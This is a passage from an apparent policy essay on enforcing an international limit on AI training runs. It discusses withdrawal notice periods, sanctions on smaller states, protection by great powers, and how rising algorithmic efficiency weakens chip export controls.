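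Time is also less of a problem with a smaller state, since it would start well behind the leaders. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begins to build a data center. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so the members would have about that long to persuade the country to stop or to prepare to resume their own work. For this reason, Finke recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal. Within that time, customs officials and chipmakers could cut off further deliveries without a vote in any international body.

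A powerful protector could still shield a smaller state from sanctions. North Korea is small and poor, but its trade with China has kept it going through two decades of UN sanctions. A state with a large AI program could similarly withstand sanctions if one of the two leading powers kept supplying it with chips. Sanctions on smaller states would therefore depend on the United States and China agreeing about the target, which they would probably find easier than agreeing to restrain themselves.

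This advantage may not last. If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, a run that needs 29,000 chips now would need about 4,800 in a year and 800 in two. Dozens of countries could buy or smuggle 800 chips. The new American licensing rule is an early test of how well suppliers can control where chips go. If investigators still find at the end of 2027 that Chinese companies are using large numbers of restricted chips through Malaysia or Singapore, sanctions on smaller states would be less reliable than those states' dependence on imports suggests.
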